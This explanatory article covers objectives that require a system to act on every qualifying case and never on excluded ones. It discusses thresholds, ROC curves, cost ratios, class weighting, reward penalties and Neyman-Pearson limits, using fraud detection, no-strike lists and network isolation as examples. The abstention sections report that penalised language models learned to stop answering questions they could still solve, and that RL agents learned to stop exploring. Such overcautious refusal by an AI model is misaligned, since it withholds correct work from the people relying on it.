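# Objectives that demand both full coverage and strict avoidance in high-stakes AI tasks

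## The two demands and the errors that break them

Many AI systems decide which cases to act on and which to leave alone. A bank, for example, might want its fraud system to block every fraudulent card payment and no genuine one. That instruction combines two demands, completeness and exclusion. Completeness means that the system must act on every case that qualifies, here every fraudulent payment. Exclusion means that it must never act on a case that does not qualify, such as a genuine payment, or on one that somebody has placed under protection. Military targeting, content moderation, medical triage and the filters that screen requests to AI models all work under instructions of this form.

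Either demand is easy to meet alone. A system that blocks every payment lets no fraud through, and a system that blocks nothing never stops a legitimate payment. A good result on one demand therefore means little until somebody has checked the other. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives an example from memory research. A person studies 25 faces, is later shown the same 25 and asked whether each is familiar, and says "yes" every time. The score is perfect, but the person may have an excellent memory or may be an amnesiac who says yes to everything. The experimenter can tell which only by including faces the person has never seen.

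When an instruction makes both demands and the system cannot fully tell qualifying cases from the rest, some errors are certain. The system may miss qualifying cases, wrongly include others, or do both, and the number of each kind is not fixed.

### Outcomes, rates and thresholds

A case either qualifies or does not, and the system either acts on it or does not, which gives four outcomes.

| | System acts | System does not act |
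|---|---|---|
| Case qualifies | True positive | False negative |
| Case does not qualify | False positive | True negative |

In fraud detection, a false negative is a failure of completeness because the system lets a fraudulent payment through, while a false positive is a failure of exclusion because it blocks a genuine customer's card. Psychologists call these errors misses and false alarms, and they call the two correct outcomes hits and correct rejections.

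Four measures come from counting the cells:

- Recall is the share of qualifying cases that the system acts on: true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives). In medicine its name is sensitivity.
- The false positive rate is the share of non-qualifying cases that the system acts on: false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives). Medical papers usually report one minus this figure, under the name specificity.
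- Precision is the share of the cases acted on that did qualify: true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives).
- The base rate is the share of all cases that qualify.

Recall uses only the top row of the table and the false positive rate uses only the bottom row, so neither depends on how common qualifying cases are. Precision uses one cell from each row, so it changes with the base rate even if the system stays the same.

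Most systems compute a score for how likely each case is to qualify before deciding yes or no. The score need not be a true probability, so long as higher scores point towards one class and lower scores towards the other (Howard, Qi and Silva, 2026, *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*). Somebody then picks a threshold, and the system acts on every case that scores at or above it. Each threshold produces one recall and one false positive rate, and that pair is the system's operating point.

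### A million cases

Suppose a system handles 1,000,000 cases, of which 10,000 qualify, for a base rate of 1%. With a strict threshold it reaches 90% recall at a 1% false positive rate. With a looser one it reaches 99% recall at a 5% false positive rate.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 99% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 5% |
| Qualifying cases acted on | 9,000 | 9,900 |
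| Qualifying cases missed | 1,000 | 100 |
| Other cases acted on | 9,900 | 49,500 |
| Precision | 47.6% | 16.7% |

At the strict threshold, the system wrongly acts on only 1% of non-qualifying cases, yet more than half of its actions are mistakes. The cause is the low base rate, with 99 non-qualifying cases for every qualifying one. If 100,000 of the million cases qualified instead, the same recall and false positive rate would give 90,000 correct actions and 9,000 wrong ones, for a precision of 90.9%.

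Loosening the threshold catches 900 of the 1,000 cases that the strict setting missed, but it also adds 39,600 false positives, or 44 for each additional qualifying case. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost ratio, which is how bad people consider one false negative relative to one false positive. This ratio has to come from outside the table. A bank should choose the looser of these two settings if it puts the ratio at 100, but not if it puts it at 10.

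### Why the demands compete

The two demands conflict because the scores overlap. Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of a foggy street at night, where an observer hears a sound like footsteps and sees a faint outline that could be a person. The evidence is usually stronger when somebody is there, but it varies because the fog thickens and thins, people differ in how they look and sound, and the observer's own nervous system adds noise. As a result, the evidence for a person is sometimes stronger on an empty street than on an occupied one.

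Fraud scores behave the same way. Some genuine payments look odd because the customer is abroad or buying something unusual, and some fraudulent ones look ordinary because the thief is buying groceries. If every fraudulent payment scored higher than every genuine one, the bank could set the threshold between the two groups and meet both demands in full. When the groups overlap, a threshold low enough to flag the thief's groceries also flags some honest customers on holiday, and raising it to spare them lets the thief through.

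Moving the threshold cannot improve both recall and the false positive rate. When the bank lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6, the system still acts on every case that scores at least 0.8, and it also acts on those that score between 0.6 and 0.8. Both rates therefore rise or stay the same. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect because it removes cases. A change can improve one rate without worsening the other only when the cases between the two thresholds are all ones the system should act on or all ones it should leave alone.

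A better model, by contrast, changes the scores themselves. If it uses evidence that the old model ignored, such as whether the customer bought a plane ticket last week, it can give honest holiday payments lower scores while leaving the scores of fraudulent ones unchanged. The two groups' scores then overlap less, so the bank can have both higher recall and a lower false positive rate.

Signal detection theory, the branch of statistics and psychology that deals with yes-or-no decisions on noisy evidence, puts a number on the difference. Suppose the scores of both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. The separation between the groups, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between their averages divided by that spread. It can also be worked out from a single operating point:

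d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. Wixted applies the formula to two imaginary people in the face-memory test. One correctly recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly recognises 16% of the new ones. The other correctly recognises 98% of the old faces but wrongly recognises 50% of the new ones. The first person scores higher on percentage correct, at 84% against 74%. But d′ is about 2 for both, so their memories separate old faces from new equally well. They differ only in caution, with the first person needing more evidence before saying yes.

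The same arithmetic shows how much a better model helps. With d′ at 2 and the threshold midway between the groups, recall is 84% and the false positive rate is 16%. If d′ rises to 3 and the threshold stays midway, recall rises to 93% and the false positive rate falls to 7%. Lowering the threshold can also achieve 93% recall with a d′ of 2, but the false positive rate is then 31%. Real scores seldom follow such regular curves. The two settings in the million-case example give d′ values of 3.6 and 4.0, so its two groups would need unequal spreads. But the distinction between separating the groups and placing the threshold does not depend on the bell curves.

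Better models also have a limit. If a fraudulent payment and a genuine one have identical records, any model that gives each record a fixed score will score them alike, so the system will treat them alike at every threshold. Only further evidence about the two payments can distinguish them. The amount of this overlap depends on the task, and it is the main reason to doubt that modelling alone will let a system fully satisfy "all of these and none of those".

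### The curve of available operating points

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one model's recall on the vertical axis against its false positive rate on the horizontal axis at every threshold. The curve starts where the threshold is so high that the system acts on nothing and both rates are zero. Lowering the threshold traces the rest of the curve, until the system acts on every case and both rates are 100%.

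A system that picks cases at random stays on the diagonal, since acting on a random 30% of cases catches 30% of each group. A perfect system passes through the top left corner, with full recall and no false positives. Real systems fall in between, and the more the scores of the two groups overlap, the closer the system lies to the diagonal. In a worked example, Howard and colleagues sweep a threshold across two overlapping sets of scores and stop where the classifier accepts 31% of one class and rejects 94.6% of the other. Its false positive rate is 5.4%, close to that of the loose threshold in the million-case example, where recall was 99%. The difference in recall is due to the quality of the two models, and no choice of threshold would remove it at that false positive rate.

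Changing the threshold moves a model along its curve, while a better model has a higher curve, at least in the region where the system has to work. The curve also determines whether a given model can meet both a recall target and a limit on false positives. Neither the curve nor the area under it (AUC), a common one-number summary, determines which point on the curve to use. In the memory test, the experimenter can move people along their curves through instructions alone. Telling people to say "new" only when sure moves them towards high recall and many false positives, and telling them to say "old" only when sure lowers both. The wording of an instruction can therefore set an operating point before anyone has mentioned a number.

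The theory behind the curve took shape in the 1950s at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group (Acoustics Today, 2021). *The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954), an early statement of it, dealt with how an observer should decide whether a varying voltage is noise alone or a signal plus noise. The psychologist John Swets took the idea from Second World War radar experts and adapted it to human decision making and later to medical diagnosis, according to an Association for Psychological Science award profile, *John Swets*. Machine learning researchers now use the same curve to judge classifiers.

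### Two meanings of exclusion

So far exclusion has meant a low rate of error across many cases. People also use "never act on these" more strictly, to ban acting on particular named things. A commander who says "do not hit civilians" is asking for something different from one who says "do not hit this hospital", and a system can follow one order well and the other badly.

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to American commands, defines "no-strike entities" that forces may not attack, among them medical, educational, diplomatic, religious and cultural sites. Regional commanders keep the list for their own areas. The list can also include objects that would otherwise be lawful targets. An analysis at Just Security, a law and policy forum, notes that commanders may restrict attacks on such objects for policy or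 military reasons, and that listing an object in practice exempts it from attack.

A false positive rate is a poor way to enforce such a ban. Suppose that 20 of the 990,000 non-qualifying cases in the million-case example are hospitals on a protected list. If the system acted on all 20, they would add only about 0.002 percentage points to its false positive rate, too little for anyone monitoring the rate to notice. A stricter threshold would not guarantee that the hospitals were spared either, since a hospital with vehicles coming and going all night may score higher than most real targets.

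The natural way to enforce a ban is to check the list first and refuse to act on anything on it, whatever its score. In principle, this removes listed sites from the trade-off between coverage and avoidance, because they stay safe at every threshold. In practice, their safety depends on the list being accurate. An entry with the wrong coordinates could protect an empty field instead of the site, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff require analysts to locate protected sites as accurately as they locate lawful targets.

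Protection can also lapse. Under the same instruction, a school that stores weapons loses its protected status, and the commander or an authorised deputy may then approve it for attack. For hospitals, the instruction cites the First Geneva Convention, under which protection may cease only after a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, has gone unheeded. Judging whether a school really holds weapons also relies on noisy evidence. For protected facilities inside a military installation, the instruction deliberately favours protection by requiring analysts to assume that the protected function continues unless they can confirm otherwise.

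The ban also does not cover every way of harming a listed site. A commander may not attack the hospital but may still attack a lawful target next door, and must then weigh the expected harm to civilians and their property against the military advantage. In that case, harm to the hospital is again subject to a trade-off instead of a firm rule.

A no-strike list doesn't protect sites that nobody listed. CNA's *Improving Protection of Humanitarian Organizations in Armed Conflict*, a study of how militaries avoid striking aid groups, describes the list as a historically narrow approach. When the processes for sharing locations fail, the remaining safeguard is for someone to recognise the site. CNA says this has often been hard, especially given recent changes in military sensors, and suggests better markings and AI tools to help. Those tools would have their own recall and false positive rate,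 with aid sites now as the qualifying cases, and a false negative would leave a clinic unrecognised.

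## How training trades one error for the other

A fraud model learns from past payments already labelled as fraudulent or genuine. The model gives each payment a score between 0 and 1, and a formula called the loss function turns the gap between score and label into a number. Training adjusts the model in many small steps to reduce the total of these numbers over all the payments. Because that total includes both kinds of error, a change that makes the model worse on fraudulent payments still counts as an improvement if it helps more on genuine ones.

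### What ordinary training assumes

The usual loss function for yes-or-no tasks is cross-entropy, also called log loss. If the model assigns probability p to a payment being fraudulent, the loss is −log p when the payment is fraudulent and −log(1 − p) when it is genuine. A fraudulent payment scored at 0.1 and a genuine payment scored at 0.9 each add 2.3 to the total, even if one mistake would do much more harm than the other.

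This does not in itself bias the model against finding fraud. Suppose a share q of the payments with a certain record are fraudulent. The average loss on them is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p equals q. A model that fits well therefore outputs true probabilities, and the bank can decide later how much weight to give each error.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) describes cross-entropy as the cost of a model's errors, averaged over different ratios between the costs of the two errors, when the best threshold for each ratio is applied to the model's scores. The average gives ratios between 1 and 10 as much weight as ratios between 10 and 100, and it treats the two errors symmetrically. Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, covers only the case where both errors cost the same.

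### The threshold that follows from the costs

Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. If a payment has probability p of being fraudulent, blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, since blocking is a mistake only when the payment is genuine. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Blocking is at least as cheap when (1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN, which rearranges to:

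p ≥ C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a more general form of this rule, which also allows for the costs of correct decisions. If blocking a genuine payment costs 10 and missing a fraudulent one costs 100, the threshold is 10 ÷ 110, or 0.091. The bank should then block even a payment that is 90% likely to be genuine, because its 10% chance of being fraudulent is above the threshold. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so costs of 1 and 10 give the same threshold.

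The formula also explains the choice between thresholds in the million-case example. Of the 40,500 cases that scored between the strict and loose thresholds, 900 (2.2%) qualified. Acting on that group is worthwhile at a cost ratio of 100, where the break-even probability is 1%, but not at a ratio of 10, where it is 9.1%.

The costs of errors can differ from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment, because this may prevent further fraud, and loses $20 by refusing a genuine one, because this annoys the customer. Approving a payment of x dollars loses x if it is fraudulent and earns 2% of x if it is genuine. A false positive therefore costs 20 + 0.02x dollars, the $20 loss plus the forgone earnings, and a false negative costs 20 + x dollars, the forgone $20 gain plus the payment itself. The bank should refuse a $50 payment once the chance of fraud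 reaches 23%, but a $1,000 payment once it reaches 3.8%. Any single threshold would be too strict on small payments or too lax on large ones.

All of this relies on accurate probabilities. A model is calibrated if about 10% of the payments it scores at 10% turn out to be fraudulent, and likewise at other scores. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a simple, common type of model, tends to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. A score of 0.091 from such a model does not mean a 9.1% chance of fraud, so Elkan advises finding the equivalent cut by experiment.

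### Why 0.5 is a cost judgment

Software that makes yes-or-no predictions needs a threshold even if nobody has specified the costs of errors. In scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, the function that returns these predictions has a hard-coded probability threshold of 0.5, according to *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*. Setting the cost formula equal to 0.5 gives C_FP = C_FN, so a bank that keeps the default implicitly treats a missed fraud as exactly as bad as a blocked customer.

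When the predicted probabilities are correct, the default threshold of 0.5 minimises the total number of errors. That is the right aim only when misses and false alarms are equally bad. In an insurance example from the scikit-learn guide, tuning the threshold to the company's own measure of value gave about 0.02. If the harm from each type of error were the same in every case, a threshold of 0.02 would imply that a miss was 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

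### Weighting and resampling

Instead of moving the threshold, many teams build the cost ratio into training by multiplying the loss on every qualifying case by a weight w. The average loss on payments with true fraud probability q then becomes −wq log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). The output that minimises it is no longer q, as Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, show in a more general derivation. It is:

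p = wq ÷ (wq + 1 − q)

This output reaches 0.5 when wq = 1 − q, or q = 1 ÷ (1 + w). Weighting fraudulent payments by 9 with a threshold of 0.5 therefore gives the same decisions as using no weights with a threshold of 0.1.

| True probability | Output with w = 9 | Output with w = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The outputs rise with the true probability in every column, so the ranking of payments and the ROC curve stay the same. But the outputs are no longer probabilities, so a second team that receives the model and applies the cost formula to its scores will set the wrong threshold. If the first team used a weight of 9 and the second sets its threshold at 0.1, that corresponds to a true probability of about 0.012. The two teams have counted the same cost twice and treat a miss as 81 times as bad as a false alarm.

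Changing the training data has the same effect as weighting but is harder to notice, because no weight appears in the code. According to Elkan's first theorem, to make a 0.5 cut behave like a cut at 0.1, a team should multiply the number of non-qualifying examples by 1/9, either by deleting eight in nine of them or by giving each a weight of 1/9. Including nine copies of each qualifying example produces the same proportions.

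Teams often resample until the two classes are equal in size, because fraud is rare and they worry that the model will ignore it. In the million-case example, this could mean training on 10,000 fraudulent payments and 10,000 genuine ones. That is equivalent to putting a weight of 99 on each fraud, so the default cut of 0.5 now acts at a true probability of 1%. The bank in effect accepts blocking up to 99 genuine payments to stop one more fraud. That number came from how rare fraud is, not from a judgment about how much harm a fraud does.

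Resampling can also damage the probabilities in ways that a formula may not fully repair. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports that, in models built from many decision trees, calibration worsened steadily as the oversampling of the rare class became more aggressive. Randomly deleting common cases did more damage, and the damage grew steeply as the classes became more unequal, partly because so little data remained. SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rare class, worsened calibration slightly, but its gains in separating the classes usually justified this.

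### When weights change what the model learns

If a model can represent the true probabilities and has enough data to find them, class weights change only the effective threshold. Something close to this happened in *A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models* (2025), which sorted drug compounds into three classes of liver-injury risk. Weighting mainly lowered the cutoff between the second and third classes. The model then classified more third-class compounds correctly but wrongly moved more second-class compounds into the third class, and overall accuracy stayed at 0.70.

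A model with limited capacity has to fit some cases badly, and the weights on each type of error influence which ones. For example, a fraud model might be able to use only one of two rules. Rule A catches 90 of 100 frauds and blocks 500 genuine payments, while rule B catches 60 and blocks 50. Unweighted training picks rule B because it makes 90 errors and rule A makes 510. If each missed fraud counts as 20 errors, the totals become 700 for rule A and 850 for rule B, so training picks rule A. The weight changes which evidence the model uses, and adjusting the threshold later would not recover rule A from a model that learned only rule B.

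Rare classes can cause a similar problem. Elkan describes how C4.5, a standard decision-tree program, often cuts the tree back to a single node when one class is very common, so the tree assigns every case to that class. It then gives every case the same score, so no threshold can separate them. Reweighting before cutting the tree back may preserve some of the distinctions. But a heavy weight magnifies labelling mistakes. With a weight of 99, one genuine payment mislabelled as fraud affects the model as much as 99 correctly labelled genuine payments.

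In very large models, by contrast, class weights may have no effect. A network with enough capacity can fit every training example almost perfectly, and multiplying a loss near zero by 9 still gives a loss near zero. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) found that class weights had a significant effect early in training, but that any lasting effect depended on choices such as when to stop. L2 regularisation, which discourages large parameter values, restored some of the effect, but dropout, another common way to limit overfitting, did not.

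A later repeat of that work, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found the early effect. It found no difference between weighted and unweighted networks on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) shows that weights keep their influence under losses that fall off more slowly than cross-entropy as the model becomes more confident. A team that sets a weight of 9 therefore can't assume that its threshold has moved to 0.1. It has to measure the trained model's recall and false positive rate.

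### Reweighting against adjusting afterwards

Autor and colleagues tested whether it helps to include the costs in training. They trained neural networks to diagnose chest X-rays and to recognise CIFAR photographs, with one class assigned 99 times the weight of the others. They either used the weights during training or trained without them and then applied the weighting formula to the finished predictions. They ran each version five times and judged both by weighted loss on unseen images, which the first version had been trained to minimise.

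Adjusting after training did better on average than weighted training in all seven comparisons. For pneumonia, which made up 0.3% of the training data, the average weighted loss was 0.749 with adjustment after training and 0.805 with weighted training. For cat photographs, the figures were 0.024 and 0.033. The gap was smallest for infiltration, another X-ray finding, at 0.211 and 0.214. The effect on final decisions was weaker. The score for the value of the classifications rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia but did not change for two of the other chest conditions.

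Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating a loss function's effect on how the model chooses a class from its effect on what the model learns about the images. A weight of 99 leads to the right choices but pushes the outputs close together. As the table of weighted outputs shows, a true probability of 10% already produces an output of 0.92, and one of 50% produces 0.99. Telling those two cases apart barely changes the loss, so training does little to teach the model the difference. The unequal severity of the two errors still has to be taken into account, either during training or afterwards, because unweighted models without the later adjustment did significantly worse on the weighted loss than models trained with weights.

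A broader comparison gives a more mixed picture. Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, ran 2,025 model fits on 45 tasks, using F1, a score that combines precision and recall, to measure the results. The baseline was a model with no correction and a cut at 0.5. Tuning the threshold on separate data raised F1 by 0.059 on average, and SMOTE together with threshold tuning raised it by 0.076. The advantage of SMOTE came entirely from one type of model:

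| Model | Gain from threshold tuning | Gain from SMOTE and threshold tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +0.044 | +0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | +0.057 | +0.036 |
| Random forest | +0.101 | +0.092 |
| Neural network | +0.035 | +0.170 |

On the three model types that allowed class weights, combining them with threshold tuning gained 0.055. Threshold tuning alone gained 0.067, so the weights added nothing on average. The neural network result suggests that resampling can sometimes improve what a model learns as well as move its threshold. These tasks are a limited guide to high-stakes systems, since 30 of the 45 were synthetic and F1 does not account for how much harm each kind of error does.

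The gain from tuning peaked at 0.120 when there were 15 to 40 common cases for each rare one, and fell to 0.045 beyond 100 to one. Musayev suggests that at those higher ratios the tuning data contained too few rare cases to find a good threshold reliably. Even so, the evidence favours starting with Elkan's original advice, which is to train on the data as given and then apply the costs to the probabilities. Weights and resampling are worth using only if they improve on that simpler method for the task at hand.

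### Adding rewards and penalties

Reinforcement learning trains a system through trial and error. The system, usually called an agent, takes actions and receives numerical rewards, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. A designer who wants an agent to find every qualifying case and never commit a forbidden act can add the two demands together:

total reward = finds − λ × violations

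The penalty weight λ (lambda) is the number of finds that one violation cancels out. Suppose an agent isolates infected computers on a company network and must never isolate a protected server. With λ at 20, a cautious policy that isolates 50 infected machines and no protected servers scores 50. A bolder policy that isolates 80 infected machines and one protected server scores 60. Training favours the bolder policy because its 30 extra finds outweigh the 20-point penalty.

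Raising λ to 50 reverses the result, since the bolder policy's reward falls to 30. But on a network three times the size, the cautious policy might isolate 150 infected machines and the bolder one 240, while still wrongly isolating one protected server. The rewards are then 150 and 190, so the bolder policy scores higher again. Enough correct isolations can outweigh any fixed penalty for a violation. A designer who wants to rule out violations entirely needs some other device, such as a constraint that the agent may not trade against reward.

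For a single decision, the sum gives the same kind of threshold as the cost formula. Suppose a correct act earns 1, a wrong one loses λ and doing nothing earns 0. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) notes that acting is then worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds λ ÷ (1 + λ). At λ = 20, the agent should act only when it is more than 95% likely to be right.

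Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, show that a larger penalty can make an agent safer but less accurate. They trained simulated vehicles to follow paths designed to leave the permitted area, so that accurate tracking conflicted with safety. They trained each setting from 10 random starts and tested every resulting agent in 1,000 episodes. In a lane-keeping task, an agent with a low penalty stayed safe in 1.8% of episodes, with a typical sideways error of 0.53 metres. With a high penalty, the same learning method stayed safe in every episode, but its error rose to 1.11 metres. In a harder task with a simulated quadrotor drone, the high penalty raised the share of safe episodes from 47.3% to 99.9% but did not eliminate violations.

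Some of the lost performance was avoidable. In the lane-keeping task, Yun and colleagues' own method restricts the agent to actions from which it can still recover safely. It was safe in every episode, with an error of only 0.53 metres, so a penalty may produce more caution than the task requires. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, notes that a smooth penalty generally becomes equivalent to a true constraint only as its weight goes to infinity, but large weights can make training unstable and the agent too conservative.

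### Learning to do nothing

The most cautious agent never acts. It commits no violations and earns 0 under the summed reward, a higher score than that of any policy whose penalties exceed its rewards for finds.

In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to cross an island in a small grid world without entering the water. Penalties early in training led the agent to give low values to nearly all positions, including safe ones. It stopped exploring and moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. It avoided the water but did not reliably reach the goal, although a safe route existed.

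Language models can fail in the same way when they are allowed to answer "I don't know". Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small model on grade-school mathematics with a reward of r for a correct answer and b for abstaining. Before this training, the model was right on about 70% of the problems it answered, so answering everything and answering nothing would give the same average reward when b is about 70% of r. The model ended every run with b below that level still answering more than 20% of the test problems, but when b was high enough, it ended every run answering 20% or fewer. In both cases, the best policy would have been to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeded b ÷ r.

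Che and colleagues give a mechanism for this kind of collapse when a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ and abstaining earns 0. At first the model answers nearly everything and loses reward on average. Answering less often reduces that loss, but because the same parameters control the decision for many questions, it also suppresses answers that would have been correct. As answers become rare, the training signal that could bring them back fades, and a standard safeguard that pulls the model towards its original behaviour fades at the same rate. The average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve appears to improve. Within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model in one test had stopped answering questions it could still solve.

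The training algorithm may replace the penalty the designer chose. One common method samples a group of responses to each question and divides their rewards by the spread within the group. When only one response in a group is an answer and the rest are abstentions, this division cancels the size of the reward or penalty and leaves only its sign. Che and colleagues show that the effective penalty is then 1, whatever the value of λ. If a designer sets λ at 4.5 to get answers only above 82% confidence, training in this regime instead pushes the model to answer whenever its confidence is above 50%.

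More moderate penalties can be useful. In one example from *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a penalty cut wrong answers from 48.4% to 7.8% while abstentions rose from 0% to 70.3%. In another, wrong answers fell from 93.8% to 9.4% and correct answers rose to 42.2%, so the penalty improved the answers as well as suppressing some.

A separate penalty for missed cases can help prevent needless silence. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model on both answerable and unanswerable questions. With no penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, the model was best at refusing unanswerable ones, but it also refused many it should have answered, and its accuracy on answerable questions dropped sharply. Adding a penalty reduced these false refusals, and a penalty of 1 worked better than 0.5 on both counts.

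Che and colleagues instead remove abstention from training. Their model must always answer and report its confidence, and training rewards both correct answers and accurate confidence. The operator applies the threshold λ ÷ (1 + λ) to the reported confidence only after training, so λ can be changed later without retraining the model. In their language-model experiments, this method raised accuracy, calibration and the share of questions answered.

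## Ways to write both demands into an objective

A bank might ask for 99% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% from a fraud model. A threshold can meet both targets only if the model's scores separate fraudulent payments from genuine ones well enough. This is worth checking before choosing a loss function or a penalty.

### Checking whether the targets are reachable

Suppose the scores of both groups follow bell curves with a spread of 1, with genuine payments centred on 0 and fraudulent ones on d. To keep the false positive rate at or below f, the threshold must be at least z(1 − f). To catch a share r of the fraud, it must be no higher than d − z(r). A threshold that satisfies both conditions exists only if:

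d ≥ z(r) + z(1 − f)

This rearranges the earlier formula for d′ into a requirement. For 99% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, the bank needs a separation of 2.33 + 3.09, or about 5.4. Other targets need the following separations:

| Recall | False positive rate of 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 99% | 4.0 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| 99.9% | 4.7 | 5.4 | 6.2 |

With d at 2, as in the face-memory test, the bank can reach 99% recall only by accepting a false positive rate of about 63%. If it limits false positives to 0.1%, recall falls to 14%. The required separation grows without limit as recall approaches 100% or the false positive rate approaches zero, so no model with scores like these can block every fraudulent payment without also blocking some genuine ones.

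If the scores do not follow bell curves, the bank can check whether the measured ROC curve passes through or above the target point. This check works poorly for very low error rates. In a sample of 500 genuine payments, one false positive gives a rate of 0.2%, so the sample is too small to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%.

If the bank cannot meet the targets, it has to find better evidence, relax a target or leave some payments undecided. The forms of objective below differ mainly in which of the two demands they relax, and by how much.

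### A cost ratio

The simplest specification is the cost ratio, which the bank can use to work out a threshold. The optimiser then determines both error rates, which can end up far from what people expect.

Suppose a bank with d at 2 counts a missed fraud as 10 times as bad as a blocked customer. If 10% of payments are fraudulent, the threshold that minimizes the weighted total of errors gives 85% recall and a 17% false positive rate. At a base rate of 1%, recall is 44% and the false positive rate is 1.6%. At 0.1%, recall is only 10%. The bank has applied its weighting correctly each time, because nearly all the borderline payments are genuine when fraud is rare. But a regulator who knew only the weighting would probably not expect the bank to miss 90% of frauds.

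### A ceiling on one error

In Neyman–Pearson classification, people set the highest rate they will accept for one type of error, and the optimiser minimises the rate of the other. A bank could cap the false positive rate at 5% and maximise recall within that limit. The method is named after two statisticians who studied the same problem in hypothesis testing.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, show that a 5% cap on the false positive rate can't be reliably enforced by the obvious method of choosing the lowest threshold that no more than 5% of sampled non-qualifying cases exceed. They tested this method on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with 1,000 cases from two bell curves with centers 2 apart. Only about half of the thresholds had an actual false positive rate below 5%, because a sample's top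 5% starts a little too low about as often as it starts a little too high. Cross-validation, which here meant averaging the rate over five parts of the data, did no better.

Their algorithm adds a safety margin. In the bank's case, it works as follows:

1. Split the genuine payments at random into two halves.
2. Train the model on one half together with all the fraudulent payments.
3. Score the n genuine payments in the other half and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
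4. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold and act only on payments that score above it. Choose the smallest k for which the chance of breaking the ceiling is at most δ, a tolerance that the bank sets.

For a ceiling of α, that chance is at most:

v(k) = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j)

To see why, let s be the score that exactly 5% of all genuine payments exceed. The threshold is too low only if it is below s, in which case at least k of the n held-out payments also scored below s. Each payment has a 95% chance of scoring below s, so v(k) is the chance of getting k or more heads from n tosses of a coin that lands heads 95% of the time. The argument makes no assumption about the type of model or the distribution of its scores.

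With 500 held-out payments and both α and δ at 5%, the algorithm sets the threshold so that 16 of them score above it, whereas the obvious method would allow 25. With d at 2, this higher threshold lowers recall from about 64% to 56%.

A guarantee also requires enough held-out genuine payments. The most cautious threshold is the highest score among them, which breaks a ceiling of α with probability (1 − α)^n for n payments. To keep that probability at or below δ, the bank needs at least log δ ÷ log(1 − α) payments. At 95% confidence, a 5% ceiling takes 59 payments, a 1% ceiling takes 299 and a 0.1% ceiling takes 2,995. With exactly 59 payments and a 5% ceiling, none may score above the threshold, so one unusual genuine payment can push the threshold very high.

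Banks have plenty of genuine payments, but the error that people most want to cap sometimes concerns the rare class. Tong and colleagues also used data from the Early Warning Project, which assesses the risk of mass atrocities, and capped the share of mass killings that the model missed. Only 60 of the 6,365 records preceded a mass killing. Holding out half of those leaves 30, but certifying even a 5% ceiling with 90% confidence requires 45. They suggest a ceiling of 20% on misses if analysts can accept false alarms on up to 40% of the other records. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the algorithm to data in multi-dimensional arrays, with a default ceiling and tolerance of 10% each.

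A ceiling does not protect the other demand. It also limits a rate rather than a number, so a 0.1% ceiling still allows 990 wrongful actions among the 990,000 non-qualifying cases in the million-case example. All 990 could affect one small group of customers without exceeding the ceiling.

### Constrained training

A team can also build the ceiling into training. People specify the limit, and training finds the penalty weight λ that enforces it. The quantity to minimise is:

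misses + λ × (false positives − limit)

Training alternates between adjusting the model to lower this total and updating λ, which is called a Lagrange multiplier. It raises λ if false positives exceed the limit and otherwise lowers it, but never below zero. On a larger computer network, enough extra finds could outweigh a fixed penalty. Updating λ avoids this problem because λ keeps rising for as long as false positives exceed the limit.

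Training may not settle on one solution, however. The earlier fraud model could use only one of two rules. Rule A misses 10 frauds and blocks 500 genuine payments, while rule B misses 40 and blocks 50. Suppose the bank sets a limit of 100 blocked payments. With λ at zero, training picks rule A, which breaks the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 1/15, training switches to rule B. But rule B blocks fewer than 100 payments, so λ falls until rule A returns. If training stops then, the bank gets a model that blocks 500 genuine payments, five times its limit.

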